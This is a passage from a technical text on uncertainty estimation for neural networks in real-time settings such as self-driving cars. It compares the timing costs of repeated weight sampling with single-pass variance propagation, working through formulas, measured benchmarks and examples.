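Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the other methods that sample the weights have to run a network several times for each image. This only means a longer wait on a recorded test set, but in a moving car the uncertainty estimate has to arrive before the planner must act.

### The time budget

Suppose the camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, one pass through the network takes 10 ms, and the car is moving at 30 metres per second. The car travels 0.3 metres during one pass. Thirty passes in a row take 300 ms, during which the car travels 9 metres and nine more frames arrive. Ten computers, each processing every tenth frame, could keep up with the camera, but each estimate would still arrive 300 ms after its frame, when the car had already travelled 9 metres.

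To draw up a budget, the engineer starts from the time by which the planner needs the estimate, subtracts the time for everything else that has to happen first, and divides the remainder by the time for one pass:

$$S_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\text{deadline}} - T_{\text{other}}}{T_{\text{pass}}} \right\rfloor$$

If reading the image, preparing it and sending the result take 8 ms, a 33 ms deadline leaves time for two passes. A 100 ms deadline would allow nine.

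The times in this formula should be close to the worst case, because a deadline applies to every frame. Suppose 99 passes out of 100 take 10 ms and the other takes 60 ms, perhaps because another program is using the memory or the chip has slowed down from heat. The average is only 10.5 ms, but a car that runs one pass per frame would miss its deadline about once every three seconds. Published speeds are often averages. For example, *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems* (2023) times 1,000 passes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, and gives the speed in frames per second. An engineer also needs the slowest times, measured on the car's own computer with all its other software running.

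One safeguard is to stop sampling at the deadline and use the samples that are ready. The estimate arrives on time but is less precise with fewer samples, so the planner should also receive the number of samples used.

### How many samples are enough

If the sampled outputs are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from S samples is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}.$$

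Halving this error takes about four times as many samples. Capturing rare outcomes takes even more. If 1 in 100 plausible weight settings would classify the shape ahead as a pedestrian, the probability that none of S samples does so is $0.99^S$, which first falls below 5% at 299 samples.

| Samples | Error of the standard deviation | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 outcome | Time at 10 ms per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
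| 5 | 35% | 5% | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 16% | 18% | 0.2 s |
| 50 | 10% | 39% | 0.5 s |
| 299 | 4% | 95% | 3 s |

In three seconds, the car travels 90 metres. Direct sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare possibilities on the road.

Too few samples can also make a network look more certain than it is. For example, the two equally plausible networks disagreed about the carriage by 0.92 bits. If we draw only two samples, half the time we get the same network twice and measure no disagreement, so the average measurement is 0.46 bits. The doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) reports the same pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits. The average entropy of the individual predictions settled after a few samples, but the measure of disagreement needed many.

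The number of samples needed also depends on the method. According to Klein, dropout often needs more passes per prediction than methods that take more computation to train. On a simple regression task, deep ensembles gave stable results with about ten members.

Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, used dropout in a network that estimates the relative position and angle of a camera and a laser rangefinder. Its intervals improved clearly between 5 and 25 passes and only slightly after that. However, when they assumed that the dropout samples were Gaussian, the 90% intervals contained the true value as little as 77% of the time, depending on the direction or angle. More passes would probably not have fixed this, because they only measure the spread of the samples more precisely, and the spread was too small. Rescaling the intervals with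 conformal prediction brought coverage to between 88.7% and 90.5%.

### Measured times on embedded processors

Klein timed 30 samples of the weights on two small ARM processors, using LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits. The table compares these times with those for a single pass through an ordinary LeNet-5.

| Processor | Images processed together | Ordinary network, one pass | 30 samples |
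|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A72 | 10 | 0.75 ms | 1,196 ms |
| Cortex-A72 | 100 | 9.5 ms | 2,708 ms |
| Cortex-A76 | 10 | 0.35 ms | 801 ms |
| Cortex-A76 | 100 | 3.1 ms | 2,489 ms |

In the top row, sampling takes about 1,600 times as long as the ordinary pass, although 30 ordinary passes would take only 23 ms. Much of the gap comes from software. Klein compiled the ordinary network and tuned it for each processor, but ran the sampled one in Pyro, a general-purpose Python library for probabilistic models. On the A72, the sampled network took only 2.3 times as long for 100 images as for 10, so most of its time on the smaller batch must have been overhead that didn't depend on the number of images. An engineer should therefore compile the sampled network before concluding that sampling is too slow.

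*The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) timed dropout on two other small Nvidia computers, the Jetson TX2 and the Jetson Nano. The paper's single-pass method took 9 to 19 ms, depending on the dataset and device, and dropout took 20 to 28 times as long. Dropout therefore took somewhere between about 180 and 530 ms, far longer than the 33 ms between frames.

### Running the samples side by side

The samples don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Cocheteux and colleagues suggest copying the input N times and processing the copies as one batch, with a different set of units switched off for each copy. They don't report how much time this saves.

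The saving depends on how much of the chip a single pass leaves idle. Klein's measurements of ordinary networks with batches of 10 and 100 images give an idea of this. For a small network without convolutions, the larger batch took only 3.2 times as long on the Cortex-A76, so the processor had spare capacity. For LeNet-5, it took 9 times as long on the A76 and almost 13 times as long on the A72. LeNet-5 already kept both processors busy, so batching 30 samples would save little. Unlike dropout, methods that draw new weights for each sample also have to generate those weights and move them through memory.

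If one chip is full, the samples can be spread over several. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, did this for training on Nvidia A100 data-centre processors. Every processor received the same data but drew its own samples. They increased the number of processors and samples together, which would ideally have kept the time per training epoch the same.

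For a vision transformer, sampling throughput rose in proportion to the number of processors, within measurement noise, up to 16 processors. For a weather model with over 200 million parameters, each processor had room for only two samples. Eight processors handled 16 samples at 80% efficiency, taking 25% longer than one processor took for two. For a small network with dropout, efficiency fell sharply beyond four processors because communication took too long compared with the computation.

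Özdemir and colleagues did not measure how long a single prediction takes. Prediction should parallelise more easily than training, because the processors don't have to exchange gradients. But the result for the small network probably applies to prediction too, since sending an image to another chip can take longer than a very short forward pass.

Using several chips creates two further difficulties. First, the estimate is complete only when the slowest chip has finished, so if each of ten chips is independently late on 1% of frames, the estimate is late on nearly 10% of them. Second, each chip has to return its mean as well as its standard deviation, because the total variance includes the spread between the chips' means, as it does with the members of an ensemble.

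### Sampling only the end of the network

If only the last layers are random, the earlier ones give the same result for every sample and need to run only once. Suppose the fixed layers take 9 ms of a 10 ms pass and the random ones take 1 ms. Thirty samples then take 9 + 30 × 1 = 39 ms, instead of 300 ms for thirty full passes. If the random layers take 0.1 ms of the 10 ms, the total falls to 9.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 12.9 ms, which fits between two frames.

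The engineer no longer captures uncertainty in the earlier layers and, as with the single-pass methods in the previous section, relies on those layers to represent a carriage differently from a van.

Ensembles can share their early layers too. Arnez and colleagues mention this design, in which several output layers, called heads, sit on one shared trunk, as a remedy for the growth of an ensemble's running time with its size. Klein measured the difference for ensembles of ten:

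| Network and processor | Images processed together | One network | Ten heads on a shared trunk | Ten separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, Cortex-A72 | 1,000 | 0.99 ms | 2.93 ms | 9.92 ms |
| LeNet-5, Cortex-A72 | 128 | 8.17 ms | 7.94 ms | 81.69 ms |
| LeNet-5, Cortex-A76 | 128 | 2.55 ms | 2.96 ms | 25.49 ms |

Ten heads added less than 3% to the arithmetic of LeNet-5. The slightly shorter time on the A72 is presumably due to automatic tuning. In the two-layer network, the heads made up most of the computation, so they roughly tripled the running time. Networks with large trunks therefore benefit most from using multiple heads.

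A car processes each image as it arrives, so the relevant time is the one for a single image. The ten-headed LeNet-5 took 0.51 ms to process one image on the A72. Dividing its time for 128 images by 128 gives 0.06 ms, about an eighth of the actual delay.

Heads that share a trunk and training data can easily agree with each other, so the version Klein tested trains them to differ on unlabelled images from outside the training set, or on training images that have been cut up and shuffled. On a test of separating ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing, the heads reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for an ensemble of five separate networks. Klein warns that the result depends on how well the additional images resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will later meet. An engineer who chooses this design therefore has to guess what those inputs will be, as with the surrogate images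 used to train for low confidence.

In *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) combine a branched network with dropout and choose more diverse subnetworks to sample. They report predictions and uncertainty estimates close in quality to a deep ensemble's, with faster inference on mobile hardware.

### Spreading the samples over time

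A system that processes video can also save computation, because consecutive frames are similar. *Defensive Perception* (2023) runs one dropout pass on each frame and estimates uncertainty from the passes on recent frames. It can also use the output of the current frame's pass as the network's answer, so it doesn't need a separate pass without dropout. On the paper's dataset, dropout added less than 1% error at rates up to 0.4, about 1% at 0.6, and a large error at 0.9.

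The drawback is that the scene changes while the samples accumulate. Ten frames span 0.3 seconds, so the oldest sample comes from 9 metres back. If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second, the distance changes by 3 metres over those frames. This alone gives the ten predictions a standard deviation of about 1 metre, even if the network has no uncertainty about any single frame. The system could correct for known motion, but a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road appears in only one sample, so the method suits slow scenes better than sudden events.

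Another option is to do the sampling before the car is on the road. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) trains a student to predict the distribution of a teacher's dropout samples in one pass. On CamVid, a set of street scenes, it compares the student with a baseline of 50 dropout passes. For fairness, the baseline reuses the results of all layers before the first dropout layer. The student's speedup over this baseline was larger than that of two earlier methods that also avoid sampling.

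The student learns the teacher's uncertainty only on the images used for distillation. If those images contain no carriages, the student may not reproduce the teacher's disagreement about one. The student can therefore be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, just like the original network. The engineer should test the student itself on unfamiliar objects rather than rely on the teacher's results.

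Sampling only when an ordinary pass gives low confidence would save time on most frames, but it would skip the unfamiliar objects about which the network is wrongly confident.

### Hardware that supplies the randomness

Ordinary processors compute their random numbers, which takes time and energy. Klein lists several designs for dedicated digital chips that generate many Gaussian random numbers for Bayesian networks. Klein also worked on a prototype that gets its randomness from light.

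In the prototype, the brightness of a light beam represents a number. Material that lets through an adjustable fraction of the light multiplies the number by a weight, and merging beams adds the results. The light source is chaotic, so its brightness fluctuates at random, and each measurement gives a new sample. The variance of the measured number of photons depends on its mean n:

$$\text{Var} = n + \frac{n^2}{M}$$

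Here M is roughly the measurement time divided by the time over which the light's fluctuations stay correlated, and it was about 10.6 in the prototype. For bright light, the second term dominates, so the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 31%, of the mean. A Bayesian network needs to set the mean and standard deviation separately. The team did this, within limits, by representing the same total brightness with either a few strong pulses or many weak ones. If the pulses fluctuate independently, splitting the light equally among four halves the relative noise to about 15%.

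The team trained a modified LeNet-5 on the digits 0 to 8 and tested it on the digit 9 as an unfamiliar input. Its measure of disagreement clearly separated the 9s from the familiar digits. But the chip had few weights and could not change them quickly, so the randomness entered only at layers that average neighbouring values. The light could not represent negative numbers, and the electronics added their own noise. Klein describes the work as a proof of concept, and it is far from a network that could detect pedestrians.

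### Will faster chips solve the problem?

A chip 30 times as fast would run the car's 30 samples in the 10 ms that one pass takes today. The objection that the problem will disappear is therefore correct if the network and camera stay the same.

In practice, both the network and the camera can change. A chip fast enough to run a network 30 times per frame could instead run one 30 times as large once per frame, and a manufacturer may prefer the larger network's more accurate answers. A camera with twice as many pixels in each direction produces four times as much data, and doubling the frame rate halves the time available. Thirty full passes still require about 30 times as much computation as one, however fast the chip is.

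The car also has limited energy on board. Suppose a pass uses 0.3 joules. At 30 frames per second, one pass per frame draws 9 watts and 30 passes per frame draw 270 watts, which the car has to supply and remove as heat. Klein notes that shrinking transistors no longer improves power efficiency as much as it once did.

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Klein measured the training of small Bayesian networks on a 16-core processor and found that most of the time went into moving data, so faster arithmetic alone would have helped little. Özdemir and colleagues' weather model is a more extreme case. Two samples filled a processor's 40 gigabytes of memory, although training needs more memory than prediction does.

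Faster chips will probably make repeated sampling fast enough for more of today's tasks, but the largest networks that a vehicle can run will still leave little time for it.

### Where sampling is already affordable

Sampling is practical when the result can wait. Özdemir and colleagues' small network forecasts Germany's electricity consumption for the next six hours from readings taken every 15 minutes, so even 299 passes would finish long before the next reading. Sampling is also practical for a network that analyzes medical scans overnight or selects recorded images for people to label.

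Slow machines have more time as well. A warehouse robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in the 300 ms it takes the car to travel 9 metres. Small networks can also meet the deadline. Klein's ten-headed LeNet-5 takes half a millisecond per image.

Even a fast car can use repeated sampling to estimate quantities that change slowly. The alignment of the camera and rangefinder normally drifts over much longer periods than a frame, so spreading 25 passes over a second would do little harm. Fog builds up over seconds or minutes, so a background process could use an ensemble to check whether the network is becoming unreliable. But when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the car needs an uncertainty estimate from the current frame. With a 33 ms deadline and a 10 ms pass, that estimate has to come from one or two passes.

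## Computing the mean and variance through each layer

The car's computer can't run thirty passes per frame, but it may be able to run one pass that takes two or three times as long as usual. Variance propagation uses such a pass to calculate the spread that sampling would have measured. Each unit of the network holds a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and each layer computes both from those of the previous layer.

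### Moment matching

In 1999, Frey and Hinton derived formulas for the mean and variance of a Gaussian variable after it passes through a ReLU, for use in a type of network that models how data are generated. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) reused these formulas to carry uncertainty through ordinary image networks.

A Gaussian distribution stops being Gaussian after a ReLU, which leaves a spike at zero and part of a bell curve above it. The next layer mixes many such distributions, the following ReLU cuts the mixture again, and soon no formula describes the result. After every layer, moment matching computes the mean and variance of the true output and passes on a Gaussian with those values.

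This choice of Gaussian has a justification. Variational inference looks for the approximation q with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the true distribution p. Measured in the opposite direction, from p to q, the closest Gaussian is the one that matches the moments. The direction matters. For the two correlated weights in the section on choosing a method, variational inference shrank each variance from 1 to 0.19, whereas moment matching would keep both at 1. (It still discards their correlation if the approximation treats them as independent.)

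The procedure starts from the mean and variance of each input value, with a variance of zero if the input is exact. It then applies one rule per layer and turns the last layer's means and variances into a prediction.

### The rule for linear layers

A unit in a linear layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Suppose input j has mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$, its weight has mean $\bar{w}_j$ and variance $s_j$, and the bias has mean $\bar{b}$ and variance $s_b$. The weights' variances could come from variational inference or from a diagonal Laplace approximation. If all these quantities are independent, the unit's output has

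$$\text{mean} = \sum_j \bar{w}_j m_j + \bar{b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_j \Bigl(\bar{w}_j^2 v_j + s_j m_j^2 + s_j v_j\Bigr) + s_b.$$

The variance follows from the average square of each product, which is $(\bar{w}_j^2 + s_j)(m_j^2 + v_j)$ for independent factors. Subtracting the squared mean $\bar{w}_j^2 m_j^2$ leaves the three terms in the bracket. Schodt, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the rule in this form, which shows where the uncertainty comes from:

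- $\bar{w}_j^2 v_j$ is uncertainty that arrives from the previous layer, enlarged or reduced by the weight.
- $s_j m_j^2$ is uncertainty about the weight itself, and it grows with the strength of the input signal.
- $s_j v_j$ arises because the weight and the input are uncertain together, and it is usually small.
- $s_b$ is uncertainty about the bias.

For an input with mean 3 and variance 0.5 and a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, the terms in the bracket are 2, 0.9 and 0.05. Only the 2 would remain if the weight were fixed, and only the 0.9 if the input were known exactly.

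In Kang and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar images often produced weak features in the later layers. When features are weak, the term $s_j m_j^2$ multiplies the weights' variances by small numbers, so the weights' uncertainty can contribute less variance for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. Sampling the same weights would give the same result, since the rule calculates what sampling estimates.

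To code the rule for a whole layer, put the means of the weights in a matrix $M$, their variances in a matrix $S$, and the means and variances of the inputs in vectors $m$ and $v$. With $\circ$ for multiplication entry by entry, the output is

$$m_{\text{out}} = Mm + \bar{b}, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = (M \circ M + S)\,v + S\,(m \circ m) + s_b.$$

This takes three matrix products where an ordinary layer needs one. Convolutions follow the same rule because each output is also a weighted sum. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023) explain in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks* that for a convolution with fixed weights, the programmer can call the library's normal convolution twice, once on the means and once on the variances with squared weights and no bias.

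The linear rule does not depend on the shape of the distributions. It is exact whenever the independence assumption holds, but that assumption generally fails in a deep network. The next section measures the resulting error.

### The rule for a ReLU

For a Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the output of a ReLU has

$$m_{\text{out}} = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

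$$v_{\text{out}} = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - m_{\text{out}}^2.$$

Here $\phi(x) = e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard bell curve, and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$, so the unit is on with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. Most numerical libraries provide $\Phi$.

If a unit's input has mean −1 and variance 1, its output has mean −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083, since $\Phi(-1)$ is 0.159 and $\phi(-1)$ is 0.242. The average squared output is 2 × 0.1587 − 0.2420 = 0.0753, and subtracting 0.083² leaves a variance of 0.068. The unit is on in 16% of cases, and its output then averages 0.53.

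A cheaper rule, the delta rule, replaces the function g by its tangent at the mean:

$$m_{\text{out}} = g(\mu), \qquad v_{\text{out}} = g'(\mu)^2\,\sigma^2.$$

Linearization works for any differentiable function and does not require Gaussian distributions. For a ReLU, it leaves the mean and variance unchanged if the input mean is positive and sets both to zero if the input mean is negative. The unit above therefore has an output of exactly 0 with no variance, and no later layer can restore the lost uncertainty.

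The table compares the two rules for inputs with a variance of 1.

| Input mean | Exact mean | Exact variance | Delta mean | Delta variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the slope the code uses at zero |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.998 | 3 | 1 |

The delta rule understates the variance for some inputs but overstates it at an input mean of 1, because it ignores that the ReLU sets negative values to zero. It is accurate when the input mean is several standard deviations from zero, so it works better for small uncertainties than for large ones.

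Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* that the delta rule's output mean does not depend on the variance. A network that uses the delta rule at every nonlinear layer therefore produces the same means as one pass with the average weights. With the exact rule, uncertainty also changes the means, as it does when averaging over sampled weights.

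### A two-layer network by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The inputs are exactly 1 and 2. Hidden unit A has weights with means −1 and 1, hidden unit B has weights with means 1 and −1, and each of these four weights has a variance of 0.2.

Before the ReLU, unit A has mean −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1, and unit B has mean −1. Because the inputs are exact, only the weights contribute variance, which is 0.2 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1 for each unit. After the ReLU, A has mean 1.083 and variance 0.751, and B has mean 0.083 and variance 0.068, as the table above shows.

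The output weights have means 1 (for A) and 3 (for B), each with a variance of 0.1. The output mean is 1 × 1.083 + 3 × 0.083 = 1.33. Its variance has three parts:

| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain hidden values | 1² × 0.751 + 3² × 0.0684 | 1.367 |
| Uncertain output weights | 0.1 × (1.083² + 0.083²) | 0.118 |
| Both together | 0.1 × (0.751 + 0.068) | 0.082 |
| Total | | 1.567 |

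The standard deviation is 1.25. With the delta rule, unit B contributes nothing, and the output has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. This mean and variance are both about a quarter too low.

Repeated sampling would converge to the same mean of 1.33 and variance of 1.57, because every step of the calculation is exact in this example. The inputs are known exactly, so the values before the ReLU are Gaussian, and the two hidden units share no weights, so they are independent. The average of 30 samples would typically miss the true mean by about 0.23.

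A Gaussian with mean 1.33 and standard deviation 1.25 does not match the shape of the output distribution. Both hidden units are off in 13% of samples, and the output is then exactly zero. Fewer than one sample in a thousand is negative, because the output weights are almost certainly positive, but the Gaussian places 14% of its probability below zero. An interval computed from it can therefore include negative outputs, which almost never occur.

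Wider layers reduce this problem. By the central limit theorem, when a unit adds up hundreds of roughly independent terms, the sum is nearly Gaussian whatever the terms' distributions. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this by comparing propagated distributions with those obtained from 20,000 samples of the weights. In a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, the two agreed closely before and after training. In networks with five layers, agreement was good at 125 and 25 units per layer but poor at 5. These tests kept the correlations between units, so they support the Gaussian assumption but provide no evidence about the diagonal approximation.

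### Rules for pooling and dropout

Average pooling replaces n neighbouring values with their average. The mean of the result is the average of their means, and its variance, again assuming independence, is the average of their variances divided by n.

Max pooling keeps the largest value and has an exact rule only for two Gaussians. With means $m_1$ and $m_2$, variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, $\theta = \sqrt{v_1+v_2}$ and $\alpha = (m_1-m_2)/\theta$, the larger of the two has

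$$m_{\text{out}} = m_1\,\Phi(\alpha) + m_2\,\Phi(-\alpha) + \theta\,\phi(\alpha),$$

$$v_{\text{out}} = (m_1^2+v_1)\,\Phi(\alpha) + (m_2^2+v_2)\,\Phi(-\alpha) + (m_1+m_2)\,\theta\,\phi(\alpha) - m_{\text{out}}^2.$$

For a block of four values, Gast and Roth apply the rule to two pairs and then to the two resulting maxima. These maxima are not Gaussian, so this introduces a small error. For four independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, pairwise pooling gives a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.46. The true values are 1.03 and 0.49.

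Dropout multiplies a value by 0 with probability p and by 1 otherwise. A value with mean m and variance v then has mean $(1-p)m$ and variance

$$(1-p)^2 v + p(1-p)\,v + p(1-p)\,m^2.$$

The last term creates variance even when v is zero. For example, dropout at a rate of 0.3 turns a fixed value of 2 into a random value with mean 1.4 and variance 0.84. Many libraries also divide the surviving values by $1-p$ to keep the mean unchanged, so for those libraries the code has to divide the mean by 0.7 and the variance by 0.49.

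The ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is undefined when the variance is zero, so Gast and Roth add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer. Schodt and colleagues use formulas that divide by the probability that a unit is on or off, which can be almost zero, so they limit $\mu/\sigma$ to the range from −3 to 3. The worked unit above can serve as a test for new code, since an input with mean −1 and variance 1 should give an output with mean 0.083 and variance 0.068.

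### Reading out a regression prediction

If the network has a single output, its mean is the prediction and its variance is the uncertainty that the weights and inputs cause. This leaves out noise in the quantity itself. If a network that predicts distances also outputs the logarithm of the noise variance, propagation gives a mean and a variance for both outputs. Write $m$ and $v_m$ for the mean and variance of the distance, and $\ell$ and $v_\ell$ for those of the log-variance. Wu and colleagues derive the combined prediction as a Gaussian with mean m and variance

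$$v_m + \exp\!\left(\ell + \frac{v_\ell}{2}\right).$$

The exponential is the average noise variance, allowing for the network's uncertainty about it. Suppose the predicted distance has mean 30 metres and variance 3, and the log-variance has mean log 4 and variance 0.5. The noise term is then 4 × 1.28 = 5.1, and the total variance is 8.1, for a standard deviation of 2.9 metres. Leaving out $v_\ell$ would give a total variance of 7.

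Schodt and colleagues avoid the second output by training the variances of the weights so that the variance of the single output covers both the noise and the model's uncertainty. This saves parameters in a small network, and it is enough for a car that slows down whenever the total variance is large. However, the total can't be used to tell whether more training data would help.

### Reading out class probabilities

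In classification, the last linear layer produces a mean and a variance for each logit. The prediction should be the average of softmax over the possible logits, because applying softmax to the means alone would discard the variances.

The simplest way to get class probabilities is to sample, but only at the end. The program draws logits from their Gaussians, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. Wieczorek and colleagues use this method because it adds little computation: a thousand draws for three classes need only 3,000 exponentials, which is negligible beside the millions of multiplications in an image network. The same draws also give the entropy-based measure of disagreement used earlier for the carriage.

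There are closed-form alternatives. For two classes, the probit formula from the discussion of Gaussian weights applies directly. For K classes, Brach and colleagues build the average from pairwise comparisons. The average probability that class k beats class j on its own is approximately

$$q_{kj} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_k-m_j}{\sqrt{v_k+v_j+8/\pi}}\right),$$

and the probability of class k among all K classes is approximately

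$$p_k = \frac{1}{2-K+\sum_{j\neq k} 1/q_{kj}}.$$

Earlier, logits of 5, 2 and 1 for "car", "van" and "pedestrian" gave probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. If each logit has a variance of 4, these formulas give 75%, 16% and 9%.

Wu and colleagues give another closed-form approximation, a second-order expansion of softmax around the mean logits. It is reliable only when the variances are small. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 90% and 10% at the mean logits, and each logit has a variance of 10. The true average probability of the first class is about 68%, but the second-order formula gives 18%, which wrongly makes the second class more likely. Sampling the logits avoids this error and adds almost no computation.

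### Propagating noise with fixed weights

Gast and Roth kept the weights fixed and assumed a small amount of Gaussian noise in every input pixel. They applied the rules to FlowNet, a network that estimates how far each point moves between two video frames, and used them during training too. They compared this version with a plain network, a network that only outputs an uncertainty at the end, and dropout with 30 samples. They trained every network on a synthetic dataset of flying chairs. The table also includes results for Sintel, an animated film that was not in the training data. The error is in pixels, and a higher log-likelihood is better.

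| Version | Frames per second | Error on Sintel | Log-likelihood on Sintel | Log-likelihood on chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 106 | 4.58 | none | none |
| Uncertainty output only | 101 | 4.52 | −6.89 | −3.59 |
| Propagation | 38 | 4.39 | −3.88 | −3.35 |
| Dropout, 30 samples | 3 | 4.56 | −7.11 | −6.18 |

Propagation took about 26 ms per frame and dropout about 330 ms. Propagation improved the log-likelihood only slightly over the much faster uncertainty output on familiar chairs, but far more on the film, so the extra computation helped mainly under covariate shift.

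The comparison with dropout doesn't test whether propagation reproduces the results of sampling, because dropout estimates uncertainty about the weights, which Gast and Roth deliberately left out. Their classification results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a propagating network with a special output layer was more accurate than the plain network (91.5% against 90.6%), but its NLL was worse (0.45 against 0.37).

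### Propagating uncertain weights

Wu and colleagues gave every weight a Gaussian and used propagation during training as well as prediction. Variational inference normally estimates its loss from a few random samples of the weights, which makes training noisy. Propagation replaces the samples by a formula. (Hernández-Lobato and Adams had used a related method to train small Bayesian networks in 2015.)

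Training by propagation gave a test log-likelihood at least as high as training with 10 samples on eight of nine small regression datasets. The largest gain was on naval data, from 5.94 to 6.29. Wu and colleagues expect both methods to reach the same result with unlimited samples, so the gain comes from smoother training and does not show that propagated uncertainty is better than sampled uncertainty.

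They tested two versions. One carries the covariance between every pair of units in a layer, and on a data-centre processor it took about as long per layer as 300 samples. The other uses a diagonal approximation and took about as long as one sample. It lost surprisingly little performance, with a log-likelihood of 6.22 on the naval data. Only the diagonal version would be fast enough to help the car.

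### Replacing dropout samples

In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) calculate the variance that dropout sampling would give for a network already trained with dropout, without retraining it. They treat dropout as a source of noise, take the means from an ordinary forward pass and propagate only the variances.

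For small networks, they carry all the covariances and use the delta rule at nonlinear layers. For image networks, where the covariance matrix would be too large, they use the diagonal approximation and the exact variance for each ReLU. They apply this version to segmenting street scenes and estimating depth from a single image.

In a toy network with dropout just before the final linear layer, propagation gave an exact result, for the same reason as in the worked example. On the standard Boston house-price dataset, propagation took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.47 for sampling. The log-likelihood was −2.65 for propagation and −2.55 for sampling, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

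Brach and colleagues propagate the mean along with the variance and add rules for max pooling and softmax. They always use the diagonal approximation. The table compares their single pass with 10,000 dropout samples on some of the same regression datasets. A lower NLL is better.

| Dataset | NLL, sampling | NLL, propagation | Time, sampling | Time, propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.51 s | 0.04 s |
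| Concrete strength | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.37 s | 0.04 s |
| Protein structure | 2.90 | 2.91 | 31.38 s | 0.05 s |
| Yacht resistance | 2.35 | 2.11 | 2.01 s | 0.04 s |
| Naval propulsion | −4.36 | −3.60 | 9.69 s | 0.04 s |

On most datasets the two are nearly indistinguishable. The naval data are an exception, which Brach and colleagues explain by saying that the inputs determine the outcome without noise and that the model uncertainty is close to zero. They also write that the speedup roughly corresponds to the number of samples, but their figures show speedups of 50 to 630 times for 10,000 samples, probably because small networks can process many samples at once.

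Their image test is closer to the car's problem. They trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unfamiliar inputs. On the unfamiliar images, the entropy from 50 dropout samples had a correlation of 0.97 with the entropy from propagation and 0.89 with the entropy from the ordinary network, which used no dropout at test time. Propagation also separated familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as 20 dropout samples did, which is more informative than the correlation, and 30 samples did slightly better. When they trained on all ten classes, accuracy was 71.7% for the ordinary network, 74.7% with sampling and 74.6% with propagation.

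Propagation can approximate sampling well and still give the wrong uncertainty, because any faults in the distribution over the weights carry through to the result. If dropout produces very little uncertainty at points far from the training data, as Grefsrud and colleagues found, an accurate calculation of dropout's variance will also give a very low value there.

The time saved can be used to compute a better distribution. Brach and colleagues combined propagation with an ensemble of five dropout networks, which separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones even better. Running five propagated passes one after another would still take too long for the car, but they would replace 250 passes if each network otherwise needed 50 samples.

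### Propagation on small processors

Klein implemented the method for the ARM processors whose sampling times appear in the previous section. The method, which Klein calls the probabilistic forward pass, treats the weights and values in the network as Gaussian, and its layers follow the linear and ReLU rules above. Standard libraries for small processors have no such layers, so Klein wrote them for TVM, a compiler that turns a network into machine code tuned for a given chip.

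Klein reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over a naive implementation of sampling. Using three matrix products per layer instead of 30 accounts for a tenfold speedup, and much of the rest probably comes from the difference in software described in the previous section.

The fairest way to measure running time is therefore to compare propagation with one ordinary pass on the same software. Propagation took 2.8 times as long as the plain network in Gast and Roth's experiment, and Wieczorek and colleagues measured between about 2 and 3 times for several recent image networks. If the car's network takes 10 ms per pass, propagation would take 20 to 30 ms. The car needs 8 ms for other work, which leaves 25 ms before the next frame, so an efficient implementation would meet the deadline and a slower one would narrowly miss it.

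## Correlations, depth and the layers of modern networks

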